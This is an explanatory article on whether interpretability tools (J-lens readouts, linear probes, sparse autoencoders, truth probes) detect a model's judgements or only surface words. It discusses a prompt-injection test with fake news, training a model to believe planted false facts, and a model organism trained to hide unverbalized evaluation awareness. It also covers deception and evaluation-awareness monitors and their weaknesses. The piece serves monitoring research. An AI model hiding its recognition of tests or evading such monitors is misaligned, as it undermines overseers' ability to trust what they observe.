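In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They tried similar instructions for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts in each category. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations. A separate probe for the property itself, which excluded the main word directions, moved by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas real examples of the property moved it by three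 to six. So "python" could rise in the readout while the model still represented the code as JavaScript. If a prompt says "Imagine that this email is fake", "fake" could rise in the same way without the model representing the email as fake.

### Words that the text doesn't supply

A word in a readout is better evidence of a judgement when the text alone doesn't explain why it appears. In one safety test, an auditor let Claude Opus 4.5 search for whatever it was curious about, then returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At one position in these results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison", along with the Chinese character for "fake". A prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model. Claude did not mention the results in its answer.

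The results were presented as real news, so "fake" is unlikely to have appeared simply because the text mentioned it. But a text can prime words that it doesn't contain. When Claude read a list whose first word was "shark", the readout soon included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In the same way, allegations of misconduct could bring up "fraud" whether or not the model believed them. "Prompt" and "injection" are harder to explain like this, because they name a specific kind of attack that has little to do with the story. Claude also decided to ignore the results, which fits the idea that it had recognised the attack. A stronger test would be to present the same news as genuine and see whether "fake" disappears.

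Gurnee and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for role-play. They had Claude play 40 characters and also gave it 12 long conversations in which the assistant's personality gradually drifted. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of the assistant's turn, though "disclaimer" appeared in none of the transcripts and "fiction" appeared only rarely. Neither ranked high when Claude played itself, or when the base model (the version before assistant training) read the same transcripts, so the text alone doesn't produce these words. But the assistant may have learned to add disclaimers to role-play, so "disclaimer" could reflect that habit more than an assessment of the conversation.

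The interpretation also depends on the setting. In a test with a faulty calculator, "hiding" appeared before the calculator returned its wrong answer, so it couldn't have been a reaction to the error. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

"False" can appear in a readout where nothing is factually false. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "False", "despite" and "although" were common in the readout right after that option. The same words appeared when the researchers began a reply with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. After factual errors, and after wrong answers about what another person would prefer, Claude almost always corrected itself or ended its turn.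 When the reply began with an option it had rejected, it usually argued for that option. "False" may therefore indicate a conflict with what the model would otherwise have written, of which a factual error is only one kind.

### Counting words for falsehood

To use a readout as a detector, researchers have to turn its words into a score. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, did this to look for signs of disbelief. They wanted to train a single model to believe any statement placed in a "facts" tag in its prompt, which would make it easier to test how models behave when they hold a particular false belief.

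Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on invented news articles, textbook passages and similar documents. A tag before each document stated a claim that the document took for granted, usually a false one. When they then put new false claims in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada, the trained model often answered as if these were true, but it might only have been playing along.

To check, Sutradhar and Roger used a J-lens on layers 16–28 of the model's 36. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, including variants. The list includes "false", "wrong" and "incorrect", but also "confusing" and the Chinese for "contradiction". These are the average counts at the end of the tag, where the model has just read the whole fact:

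| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Trained to believe one false fact | the same fact | 0.006 |
| Trained to believe one false fact | other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | false | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the tag | true | 0.010 |

The original model's results are good evidence that the score is related to judgement, because each false fact had a true counterpart and plain statements about capitals or planets don't contain words like "false". The models trained on a single fact provide even better evidence. Their score was almost zero for the fact they had learned but much higher for facts other models had learned, so it depended on what the model had learned as well as on what the text said.

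However, false statements also tend to be surprising, and words like "confusing" could reflect that surprise. Comparing the false statements with their true counterparts doesn't rule this out, because most of the true ones are presumably familiar. Surprising true statements would be a better comparison.

The near-zero score of the model trained to believe the tag is harder to interpret. The J-lens measures how ready a model is to say a word, so training a model not to voice doubt could lower the score without changing its judgement. The training documents may have had this effect, because an editing step removed hedging and any allusion to the true fact from them.

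Sutradhar and Roger ruled out the possibility that training had changed the activations in a way that made a lens fitted to the original model stop working. They fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the scores for true and false facts in the tag still differed by at most 0.004. But the new lenses, like the original, measure how ready a model is to say a word, so they can't show whether the model stopped disbelieving the false facts or still disbelieves them without being ready to say so.

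Another test used false statements from an older dataset. The original model scored 1.46 with the statements in the tag and 1.74 with them in the system prompt without the tag. The trained models scored at most 0.01 with the tag, but only 0.31–0.34 without it. Training had made falsity words rarer even where it wasn't meant to make the model treat the statement as true. This could mean that the models had become more likely to treat statements in system prompts as true, or just less likely to produce the word "false".

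The best independent evidence comes from arguing with the models. Sutradhar and Roger asked about each of 80 false facts in four conversations and objected twice to the model's answer. The original model asserted the fact and stuck to it in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained to believe the tag did so in 47%. The rate rose to 55% after further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. Models with fewer falsity words in their readouts also appeared to believe the false facts more firmly.

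The evidence is mixed when we compare individual facts within one model. After the extra training, the model was less likely to stick to facts with higher falsity scores (a rank correlation of −0.37), and the score separated facts it never stuck to from the others with an AUROC of 0.79. Before the extra training, the correlation was 0.03 and the AUROC 0.47, so the score did not predict which facts the model would defend. That model failed to maintain the false fact in more than half of its conversations despite a falsity score near zero. It may sometimes have given in to the user without changing its mind, so whether it maintained a fact is an imperfect test of belief. Still, I would trust a high falsity score in an untrained model much more than a low one in a model whose training discouraged doubt.

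### Word lists for evaluation awareness

Gurnee and colleagues used a list of only two words, "fictional" and "simulation", to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Their score is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives these words, minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared it with another method, which translates activations into short descriptions. That method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The two-word score separated these 198 from a sample of the other positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

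This shows that two ways of reading the same activations tend to agree, but not that either is right. The score would also raise many false alarms, because flagged positions are rare. An AUROC of 0.853 roughly allows a threshold that catches three quarters of them and wrongly includes a fifth of the rest. That threshold would produce about 150 correct alarms and almost 19,000 false ones.

Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets of tests, as it should if the score measures evaluation awareness. But only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher on average than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and note that "fictional" might also appear when someone is discussing a novel.

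In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested word lists against a different kind of label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. Whether the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. When the system prompt said the interaction wasn't an evaluation, the symbol appeared in under 1% of answers on every dataset where they tried this.

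They then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. One J-lens score copied the two-word method. Another used a longer list of evaluation words, including "test", "exam", "score" and "fake", and subtracted the score for deployment words such as "user", "customer" and "app". These are the AUROCs just before the model began its reasoning:

| Prompts | Two-word list | Longer lists |
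|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two lists probably measure different things. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged scenario, such as an invented company whose AI assistant has a chance to blackmail someone. But Donnelly and colleagues' model mostly reacted to prompts that looked like exam questions. With its usual system prompt, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A model can recognise an exam question without judging it fictional. A low score on the two-word list therefore doesn't show that the model failed to recognise a test,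 or even that the J-lens failed to detect that recognition.

Some of the longer lists' advantage could also be luck, because their score was the best of 22 J-lens scores and the researchers reported it at the best of 11 positions. The lists also contain many everyday words, so a user who asks for help with a customer app could raise the deployment score, and one who pastes in an exam could raise the evaluation score, regardless of what the model has recognised. On BBH, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, far better than either list.

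The model's training discouraged it from talking about evaluations, which may have made the task harder for any word list. But a monitor is most useful when a model recognises a test and doesn't say so, and a method based on how ready the model is to say certain words may be weakest in that case.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

A basic check is whether a readout does better than counting the words in the text. In the small hint-detection test described earlier, the J-lens did so only narrowly. The commenter who ran the test also repeated it on the same questions without hints, keeping the old labels, so a detector of hint use should have scored about 0.5. The J-lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The whole interval is above 0.5, so some of the original score may have come from the questions themselves, although the commenter describes the result as chance.

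It also helps to search the whole context for the word, its synonyms and its translations. If the word has to be there, comparisons between prompts that all contain it can still be informative. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes prompts with the cue word "morally", which made moral words rank highest in the J-lens for nearly every pair of items, so the top of the list was uninformative. But the moral words still scored higher for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms, with AUROCs of 0.84–0.96.

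If "false", "untrue" and the Chinese word for "false" all appear in a readout, it is less likely to reflect a single word form or an unrelated use such as "false teeth". Priming could still explain the result, because related words tend to rise together, as they did after "shark". Agreement across languages is evidence that the readout reflects a concept, but the model could be using that concept only because the text is about lies.

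Matched texts that call for opposite judgements are a better test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a message from someone whose pain was gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the readout showed "safe" and "safely". When it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the readout showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's readout showed words like "pain" and "now" in both cases. Since only the dose differed, the topic can't explain the change in Claude's readout.

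Another test is to compare readouts when the model has to make a judgment and when it doesn't. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) describes a readout that became more informative when the model had to assess a proposed answer. Adding the readout's direction to the activations also shifted the model's verdict. If a word appears just as strongly when the model doesn't have to judge anything, it is more likely to come from the text, although a model could also judge a claim without being asked.

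A researcher could test "false" by comparing "It is false that Paris is in Italy" with "It is false that Paris is in France". Both contain "false", but only the first applies it to a false claim. If "false" scores higher at "Italy" than at "France", the word's presence in the sentence can't explain the difference. The unusual pairing of Paris and Italy still could, so the comparison should also include surprising truths, such as "A banana is a berry".

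## Which tests show whether a probe or feature has learned only words?

A probe's direction depends on labelled examples, unlike the direction a lens uses for "false", and training finds whatever best separates the two groups. If every deceptive text in the training data contains "pretend" and no honest one does, a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting that word alone. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, but researchers often pick out the "reasoning" or "deception" features by comparing two groups of texts, which can lead to the same mistake.

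### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a related worry. A powerful enough probe might learn a task by itself and use the activations only to tell which word it has been given. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. The test has four steps:

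1. Train a probe to predict the real tags and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and keep that tag wherever the word occurs.
3. Train a probe of the same kind to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them better than chance only by memorising each word's tag. For words that weren't in the training data, it can only guess. If a share $c$ of the test words were in the training data, and a guess is right with probability $q$, the highest possible accuracy is $c + (1-c)q$.

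| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its slightly better tagging may therefore reflect its greater capacity rather than anything about ELMo that the linear probe missed.

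Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was also more accurate on random tags there (71.2% against 65.2%). The first layer may have the advantage only because word identity is easier to recover from it. A probe on an untrained network, which received ELMo's word vectors but had learned nothing about context, still tagged 96.3% of words correctly.

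Later work criticised the method. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. The control also removes ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same random tag. In the experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So a low control score can mean that the probe is bad at memorising, or that words are hard to identify from the activations.

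The more serious limitation is that a selective probe may still have learned only a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property in question, but the "pretend" probe shows why this doesn't follow. A small linear probe may be able to detect one word even if it can't memorise arbitrary labels for thousands. It would then do well on the real task and badly on the control, so its selectivity would be high.

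The survey also describes the control as giving random labels to inputs. If the inputs are whole texts and the test texts are new, no probe can beat guessing on this control, so every probe that works on the real task will pass.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) extends control tasks to short phrases by giving each pair or triple of neighbouring words its own random label. This measures how well a probe can memorise phrases, but a probe that relies on a single cue could pass this version too.

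### What the text alone can predict

A text-only baseline measures how well someone could predict the label without access to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical procedure for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. The researchers turn each prompt into a list of word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily. They fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word and adds the weighted counts. The probe is the same kind of classifier and uses the same data split. The researchers also tried word pairs, short character strings and prompt length, and chose character strings as the baseline because they worked best.

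*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats both such a classifier and always guessing the more common label.

The choice of baseline can make a great difference. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports these results for recognising which of ten emotions a description conveys:

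| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe on the token vectors that enter the model | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points above the word-count baseline. The first comparison shows that the labels are predictable, but only the second helps test whether the model's layers add anything beyond the words.

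Text alone can predict some safety-related labels almost perfectly. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts predicted toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with AUROCs of 0.90–0.98. They did less well on sentiment, where "not bad" is positive despite containing "bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports scores of 0.84–0.97 for identifying sycophantic answers by their words. Activation probes scored 0.03–0.08 higher in Llama and 0.01–0.03 higher in Gemma.

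A small improvement doesn't show that the probe relies on words. If the wording in a dataset predicts the label almost perfectly, a probe for the concept and a probe for the words will both score near 1, so we can't use that dataset to distinguish them.

A large improvement over word counts isn't conclusive either, because a probe could score higher just by recognising synonyms. Word counts treat "lie" and "fib" as unrelated, but a model's vectors for them are likely to be similar. A second baseline can check for this by using the model's own token vectors before any layer has processed them. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this baseline for probes that detect authorship. In the emotion experiment, it did no better than word counts, which suggests that the extra 9 points depend on context.

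The baseline should also have access to the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict a model's decision about whether to intervene. The probes were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model began to reason, but much better afterwards. This shows that the prompt alone didn't determine the decision. However, the reasoning may have stated the decision, so a fair baseline at that point would have to include the reasoning text.

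Choosing among dozens of layers can also give a probe an unfair advantage. *Why2Speak* avoided this by choosing the layer using only training data.

### When the wording misleads

Comparing a probe with its baseline is more informative when the wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes anything, as booking a flight does. In one misleading request, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

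The probe for Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right on 94.0% of ordinary requests, compared with 86.0% for the best text baseline. On 220 misleading requests, the probe scored 60.5% and the best baseline scored 38.6%. The probe's lead grew from 8 to 22 points, so it used something the baselines missed. But its accuracy fell by more than a third, so it was also sensitive to misleading wording.

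The results for each property make the probe's lead look less impressive:

| What the wording disguises | Requests | Probe | Best text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside information | 77 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Need for processing | 70 | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| Whether anything changes | 73 | 97.3% | 79.5% |

The lead is only six requests for the first property and eight for the second. The third property is the clearest success, but Choo and colleagues defined it by the literal verbs in the request. "Find a hotel" doesn't count as changing anything, even if the user means to book one. Because the label follows the verbs, predicting it well is weak evidence that a probe has learned more than words.

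### New words and matched words

Another approach is to keep the cue words out of the test data. A researcher could do this in three steps:

1. Fit a text-only baseline and list the words that predict the label best.
2. Divide these words into two groups.
3. Train the probe on texts with words from the first group, and test it on texts with words from the second.

For example, a researcher could train a deception probe on texts containing "lie" and "pretend", then test it on texts that use "mislead" and "conceal" instead. If its accuracy fell to chance, the probe had probably learned the particular words. If its accuracy stayed high, memorised words couldn't explain the result, but the probe might still be responding to talk of deception rather than deception itself.

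A probe that works on held-out topics may still have learned only words. Choo and colleagues reserved five of 25 subject areas for testing, but words like "calculate" and "book" can occur in any of them. Translation changes nearly all the words at once, so it was a good sign that the propositional probes described earlier still worked in Spanish.

Pairs with similar wording and opposite labels can rule out more. Schwarz's harmfulness probes, for example, did much worse on such pairs. Even in a close pair, though, some word usually differs, and the probe could rely on that word. The solution is to use each word equally often on both sides:

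| True | False |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Paris is in Italy. |
| Rome is in Italy. | Rome is in France. |

Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Leaving out "is in", the total for the two true sentences is

$$(w_{\text{Paris}} + w_{\text{France}}) + (w_{\text{Rome}} + w_{\text{Italy}})$$

The total for the two false sentences contains the same four weights, so it equals the total for the two true ones. But if both true sentences scored above some threshold and both false ones below it, the true sentences would have the larger total, so no choice of weights can get all four right. A probe that does get them right must be using the way the words combine, though it could still be tracking how often "Paris" and "France" occur together rather than whether the sentence is true.

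### When the format gives the answer away

Texts can also differ in length, layout and source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, the last of which means finding the best explanation. The questions for each kind came from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was right 100% of the time. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, was necessarily also right 100% of the time because the two sets of labels coincide.

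The researchers then used regression to remove the parts of the activations they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to chance, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

The drop in accuracy to chance doesn't show that the model fails to represent the three kinds of reasoning, because accuracy would have dropped even if the model did represent them. The benchmark determines the kind of reasoning, so removing information about one also removes information about the other. The regression gives the three groups of activations almost the same average, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to separate them by.

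Another of the paper's figures looks wrong. Abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four. A classifier given only the number of options should identify every abductive question and get half of the rest right by chance, for 67% accuracy, but the paper reports 33.3%.

The model's written answers provide better evidence. Sahoo and colleagues compared each answer with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the question's label only 42.5% of the time. This suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, although they measured similarity using the model's own activations.

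The original 100% is still no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning. Researchers could check this by writing deductive and inductive problems in both formats, training the probe on one format and testing it on the other.

### Planting the cue

All the tests so far use texts that researchers prepare in advance. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, instead wrote new texts to challenge the interpretation of each feature. Their procedure has three stages:

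1. **Find candidates.** Compare feature activations on written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions to maths problems, with activations on ordinary web text. Keep the 100 features that differ most.
2. **Inject tokens.** Find the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, and insert a few of them into web text. Typically, this means three tokens in a passage of 64. Try eight ways of inserting them and keep the one with the largest effect.
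3. **Search for counterexamples.** If injection has little effect, have a language model guess what pattern activates the feature. It then writes texts that have the pattern but contain no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoid the pattern.

The researchers used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, to measure how strongly features responded to a few injected tokens. In the main experiments on Gemma 3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, 45–90% of the candidate features showed an effect of at least 0.2, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Only 23–66% reached 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. In two Gemma 2 models, 43–56% reached 0.2, but at most 8% reached 0.8.

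Injection didn't always reproduce the full response to reasoning either. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the median activation was 26 on web text, 69 after injection and 144 on reasoning text. The averages, which were 417, 550 and 558, make the effect look almost complete.

In the third stage, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples for each feature, producing five texts without reasoning and five paraphrases of reasoning texts per round, for up to ten rounds. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini then judged from all the evidence whether the feature tracked reasoning. It concluded that none of the 248 features tested in the main experiments did, with high confidence for 236 of them.

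Some false alarms are convincing. One feature was active on plans for the steps of an argument, but it also responded to directions for tourists who "first need to" cross a jungle to reach a ruined temple. Another responded to instructions for packing china, apparently because they contained words like "separately" and "individually".

The paraphrases are weaker evidence. In one original text, the writer planned how to answer a question about recent progress in AI. The paraphrase mostly stated that generative AI was advancing quickly. It kept the topic but lost most of the reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning should have become less active too.

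The search shows that counterexamples exist, and they seem to have been easy to find, since two rounds or fewer were enough for three quarters of the features whose round counts the paper reports. But Gemini was trying to fool the features, so the search is weak evidence of how often they would be wrong on ordinary text.

### Why sparsity may favour cues

A sparse autoencoder has to describe each activation with a few features, and Ma and colleagues argue that this makes a recurring word easier to keep than a varied process. In their simplified model, an activation is

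$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over many other directions, which stands for the varied content of the reasoning. The autoencoder pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activation. If all the directions are perpendicular, the best solution is to shrink every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and set those below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

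Suppose $a = b = 1$, the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue and the reasoning then have the same squared length on average. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so 64% of its squared length survives. The reasoning has a typical coefficient of 0.1 in each direction, and most fall below the cutoff of 0.2, so on average about 1% of its squared length survives.

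The result depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, sparse coding would preserve it as well as the cue. The model also starts from given directions and doesn't cover how an autoencoder would learn them.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond both to a cue and to part of the reasoning process, and that reasoning might be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly. They also tested only features selected by comparing two kinds of text. Their results show that this selection method is unreliable, but they don't show that language models lack representations of reasoning.

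A different kind of autoencoder seems to do better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32–512 tokens. They then ran two tests. In the first, they removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the reasoning, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which still expresses backtracking. In the second, they kept the cue words but removed the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

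In Qwen3.5-9B, features from two autoencoders trained on individual tokens detected less than 5% of backtracking passages that lacked the usual cue words. A feature from an autoencoder trained on passage averages detected 66% of them, and it largely ignored passages that had the cue words but no backtracking. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on those words, even though the token-based features mostly missed it. The 66% is for only one of the five kinds of reasoning studied.

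### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. For example, the model may use a cue word but not use a concept that a probe can recover. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, under instructions to answer deceptively. The researchers broke the probe's score down into the contributions of sparse autoencoder features:

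$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. They ranked the features first by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and then by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

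Next, they removed features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6% of statements, and removing random features changed it for 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. So the probe-only features have some effect on the answer, and the advantage of the shared features is smaller on new statements.

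Part of the gap comes from how the researchers ranked the probe's features. Their ranking ignores how active each feature is ($f_i$), so it can favor features that line up well with the probe but are inactive on these statements. Removing those features changes nothing. When the researchers also took activity into account, removing 16 of the probe's features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that lined up best. This weakens the claim that the model doesn't use what the probe detects, but supports the narrower claim that a probe's direction alone doesn't show which features matter.

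In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" only 4 times. The answers didn't become more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the model towards "False".

However, the features may only make the model more likely to say the word "True". The researchers selected them partly for their effect on this word. The model was also told to give the wrong answer, so evidence that a statement is true should have favoured "False". To separate the two explanations, the researchers could ask the model to answer with arbitrary letters and switch the letters' meanings between prompts. If removing the features still favoured whichever letter meant "false", their effect couldn't come from the word "True" alone.

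## Do truth probes follow truth or features of the sentence?

A truth probe takes the activation at the end of a statement and estimates whether the statement is true. It doesn't depend on the vocabulary, unlike a count of words such as "false" in a J-lens readout. Many truth probes classify simple statements almost perfectly, and researchers often call the direction they find a "truth direction". But a direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Italy" could instead track how closely the two names are associated, how predictable the last word is, or whether most people would agree. To find out, researchers have looked for false statements that have these properties and true statements that lack them.

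### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements learns what people consider true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One must be true and the other false, and the probe is trained to find a direction that separates them without being given labels for which is true.

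The two texts also differ in their last word, which has a strong effect on the activation. To remove this effect, Burns and colleagues normalised the two groups separately, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation:

$$\tilde h(x_i^+) = h(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h(x_i^-) = h(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the texts for question $i$ that end in "Yes" and "No". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. "Are cats mammals?" then gives (5, 1) for "Yes" and (−5, −1) for "No", while "Are cats birds?" gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). The average is (5, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (−5, 0) for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its activations makes the first coordinate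 0 for every text and leaves the second, which encodes truth, unchanged.

The probe turns each normalised activation into a probability $p$, and training minimises this loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\right)$$

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers chose whichever gave the higher accuracy, which means a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

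Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was as accurate as before. This suggested that CCS had found something other than the word the model was about to say.

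### Banana and Shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $g$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that outputs $p(x^+) = g$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - g$ has zero loss, because its outputs add up to 1, making it perfectly consistent, and one of them is 0, making it perfectly confident. Whether training finds truth or some other property therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

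The researchers tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling it "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With these words in place, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews no better than chance. The simpler methods separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points. A probe trained with labels still worked, so the activations contained the information about the reviews.

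The same added word follows both "positive" and "negative" for a given review, so it isn't obvious how that word could satisfy the CCS loss. If "Banana" only added the same vector to both activations, a linear probe would give both texts the same probability, and the loss would be high. The model must therefore encode "positive" and "negative" differently at "Banana" than at "Shed". Normalisation removes a word's average effect but not the way it combines with other words. Removing all such combinations would also remove truth, which depends on how the label combines with the review.

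In a more realistic version, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion. They may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only reflect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match. The prompt also included a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, which made the label that agreed with hers more predictable.

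A third version avoids the matching words. In the prompt's examples, Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, and the stated reason is that she dislikes capitalism. For a new text about a company, with no answer from Alice, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic. A direction for predictable text could still explain the CCS result, since the examples make Alice's wrong answer the expected one.

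### What "not" does to a truth probe

Probes trained with labels had trouble with a much more ordinary word. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on statements with "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges cover three layers:

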